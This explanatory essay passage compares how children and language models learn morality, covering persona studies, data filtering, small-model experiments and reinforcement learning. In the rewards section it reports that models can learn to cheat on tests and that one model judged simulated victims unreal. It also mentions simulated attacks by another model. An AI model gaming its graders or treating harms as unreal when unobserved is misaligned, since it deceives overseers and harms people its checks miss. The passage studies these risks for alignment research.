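*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer separation between the Assistant and the characters in its stories. The study compared a model's internal features when it answered as the Assistant, played a role and wrote a story. A core of features associated with the Assistant was present in the roles but not in the story characters. This doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence from the stories about spiteful advisers. A model may keep a character separate from the Assistant while writing about him and still pick up his habits when developers train it on many such stories.

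### A head start on caring

Children may be born with some concern for others, though the evidence from infants is weak. A model starts with none, because its parameters are random before pretraining. If children do have this concern from birth, they may need fewer examples than a model does to learn right from wrong. A sheltered child could then learn it even if a model trained on text with equally little wrongdoing did not.

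But developers usually start shaping the Assistant only after pretraining, and by then the model has learned a great deal from people who care about each other. Marks and colleagues cite research that found a pattern of activity in base models associated with helpful, professional people. After post-training, the model represents the Assistant as similar to these characters. So a model may have a head start of its own before anyone begins to teach it how to behave.

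This head start comes from the same corpus as the cruel characters, so a developer who filters them out may also weaken the head start that later training relies on. Parents who hide a frightening book don't face this problem, because hiding it can't change what their child was born with.

### Copies, labels and second attempts

Minder and colleagues trained five main versions of their model at each of two sizes, and some versions differed only in when they received the comments. A developer can also make a badly behaved model on purpose, study it and delete it. Parents have good reasons not to experiment with harmful exposure, but most of these don't apply to a small model that nobody will use.

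Developers can also label what a model reads. Maini and colleagues tagged unsafe content in their models' training data, but a parent could not flag every cruel remark a child overhears.

These advantages shrink as models grow. Developers can't afford to retrain their largest models repeatedly, so they rely on experiments with small ones. The benefit of early comments in Minder and colleagues' experiment grew almost fivefold between two models, both tiny by current standards. Other effects of exposure might grow, shrink or reverse in a much larger model.

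### Rewards as consequences

Pretraining has nothing like Ana's tears or the teacher's anger, but the scores in reinforcement learning might play a similar part.

In a published conversation, the blogger Scott Alexander and Yudkowsky discuss a story psychologists tell about a child whose parents punish him for stealing. The child might learn not to steal, or only not to get caught. Reinforcement learning has the same ambiguity, and models trained with it can learn to cheat on tests. But it provides consequences for the learner and not necessarily for a victim. Ana cries even when the teacher isn't watching, whereas a harm the grader misses doesn't affect the model's score.

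Developers could reduce this difference by training models with simulated people who react to the model's actions, and basing its score partly on how those people fare. OpenAI's success in rewarding beneficial traits suggests that rewards can improve conduct broadly. But a simulated victim is still text, and a capable model may conclude that no real person is involved, as GPT-6 Astra usually did in AISI's exercises.

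*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that even a well-behaved model won't mature as a person would. The essay accepts that Claude currently behaves in a fairly human way. But people revise their goals as they learn more about the world, while heavy reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics changes a model in whatever ways raise its score. The training data also contains no real examples of a kind, superhumanly intelligent being to imitate. The essay therefore predicts that a model that became superintelligent this way would end up with different values from those that people would reach by growing wiser.

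One commenter replied that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no such examples either. Another expected motives from earlier training to persist, because a model wouldn't suddenly start predicting what a superintelligence would do. Developers expanded post-training substantially in 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not have the impression that this made the persona account worse at predicting behaviour. They still think the account could become much less useful as training grows.

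### What carries over from children

Both children and language models can tell right from wrong and still fail to act on it, as in the sticker study and the simulated attacks by Mythos 5, though probably for different reasons. Judging the children or the model only by their answers to questions about right and wrong would have made them seem better than they were.

Children and language models both probably learn much about right and wrong from how other people respond to a wrong. Heyes's distinction between learning from people and learning about them applies to a page about fraud as well as to a fight over a truck. Mothers insist most firmly when an infant hurts someone, and models trained on harmful text with an explanation did better than models trained on no harmful text. But the response has to be informative. The words "do not use" gave a small model no explanation that could improve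 its code, just as "because I said so" gives a child no reason she could apply to a new case.

Learners can also miss the point of a good lesson, as many children did with the cartoon about the three-legged dog, and as Google DeepMind's model did when it asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?" Someone who checked only the cartoon or the training examples would have missed both mistakes.
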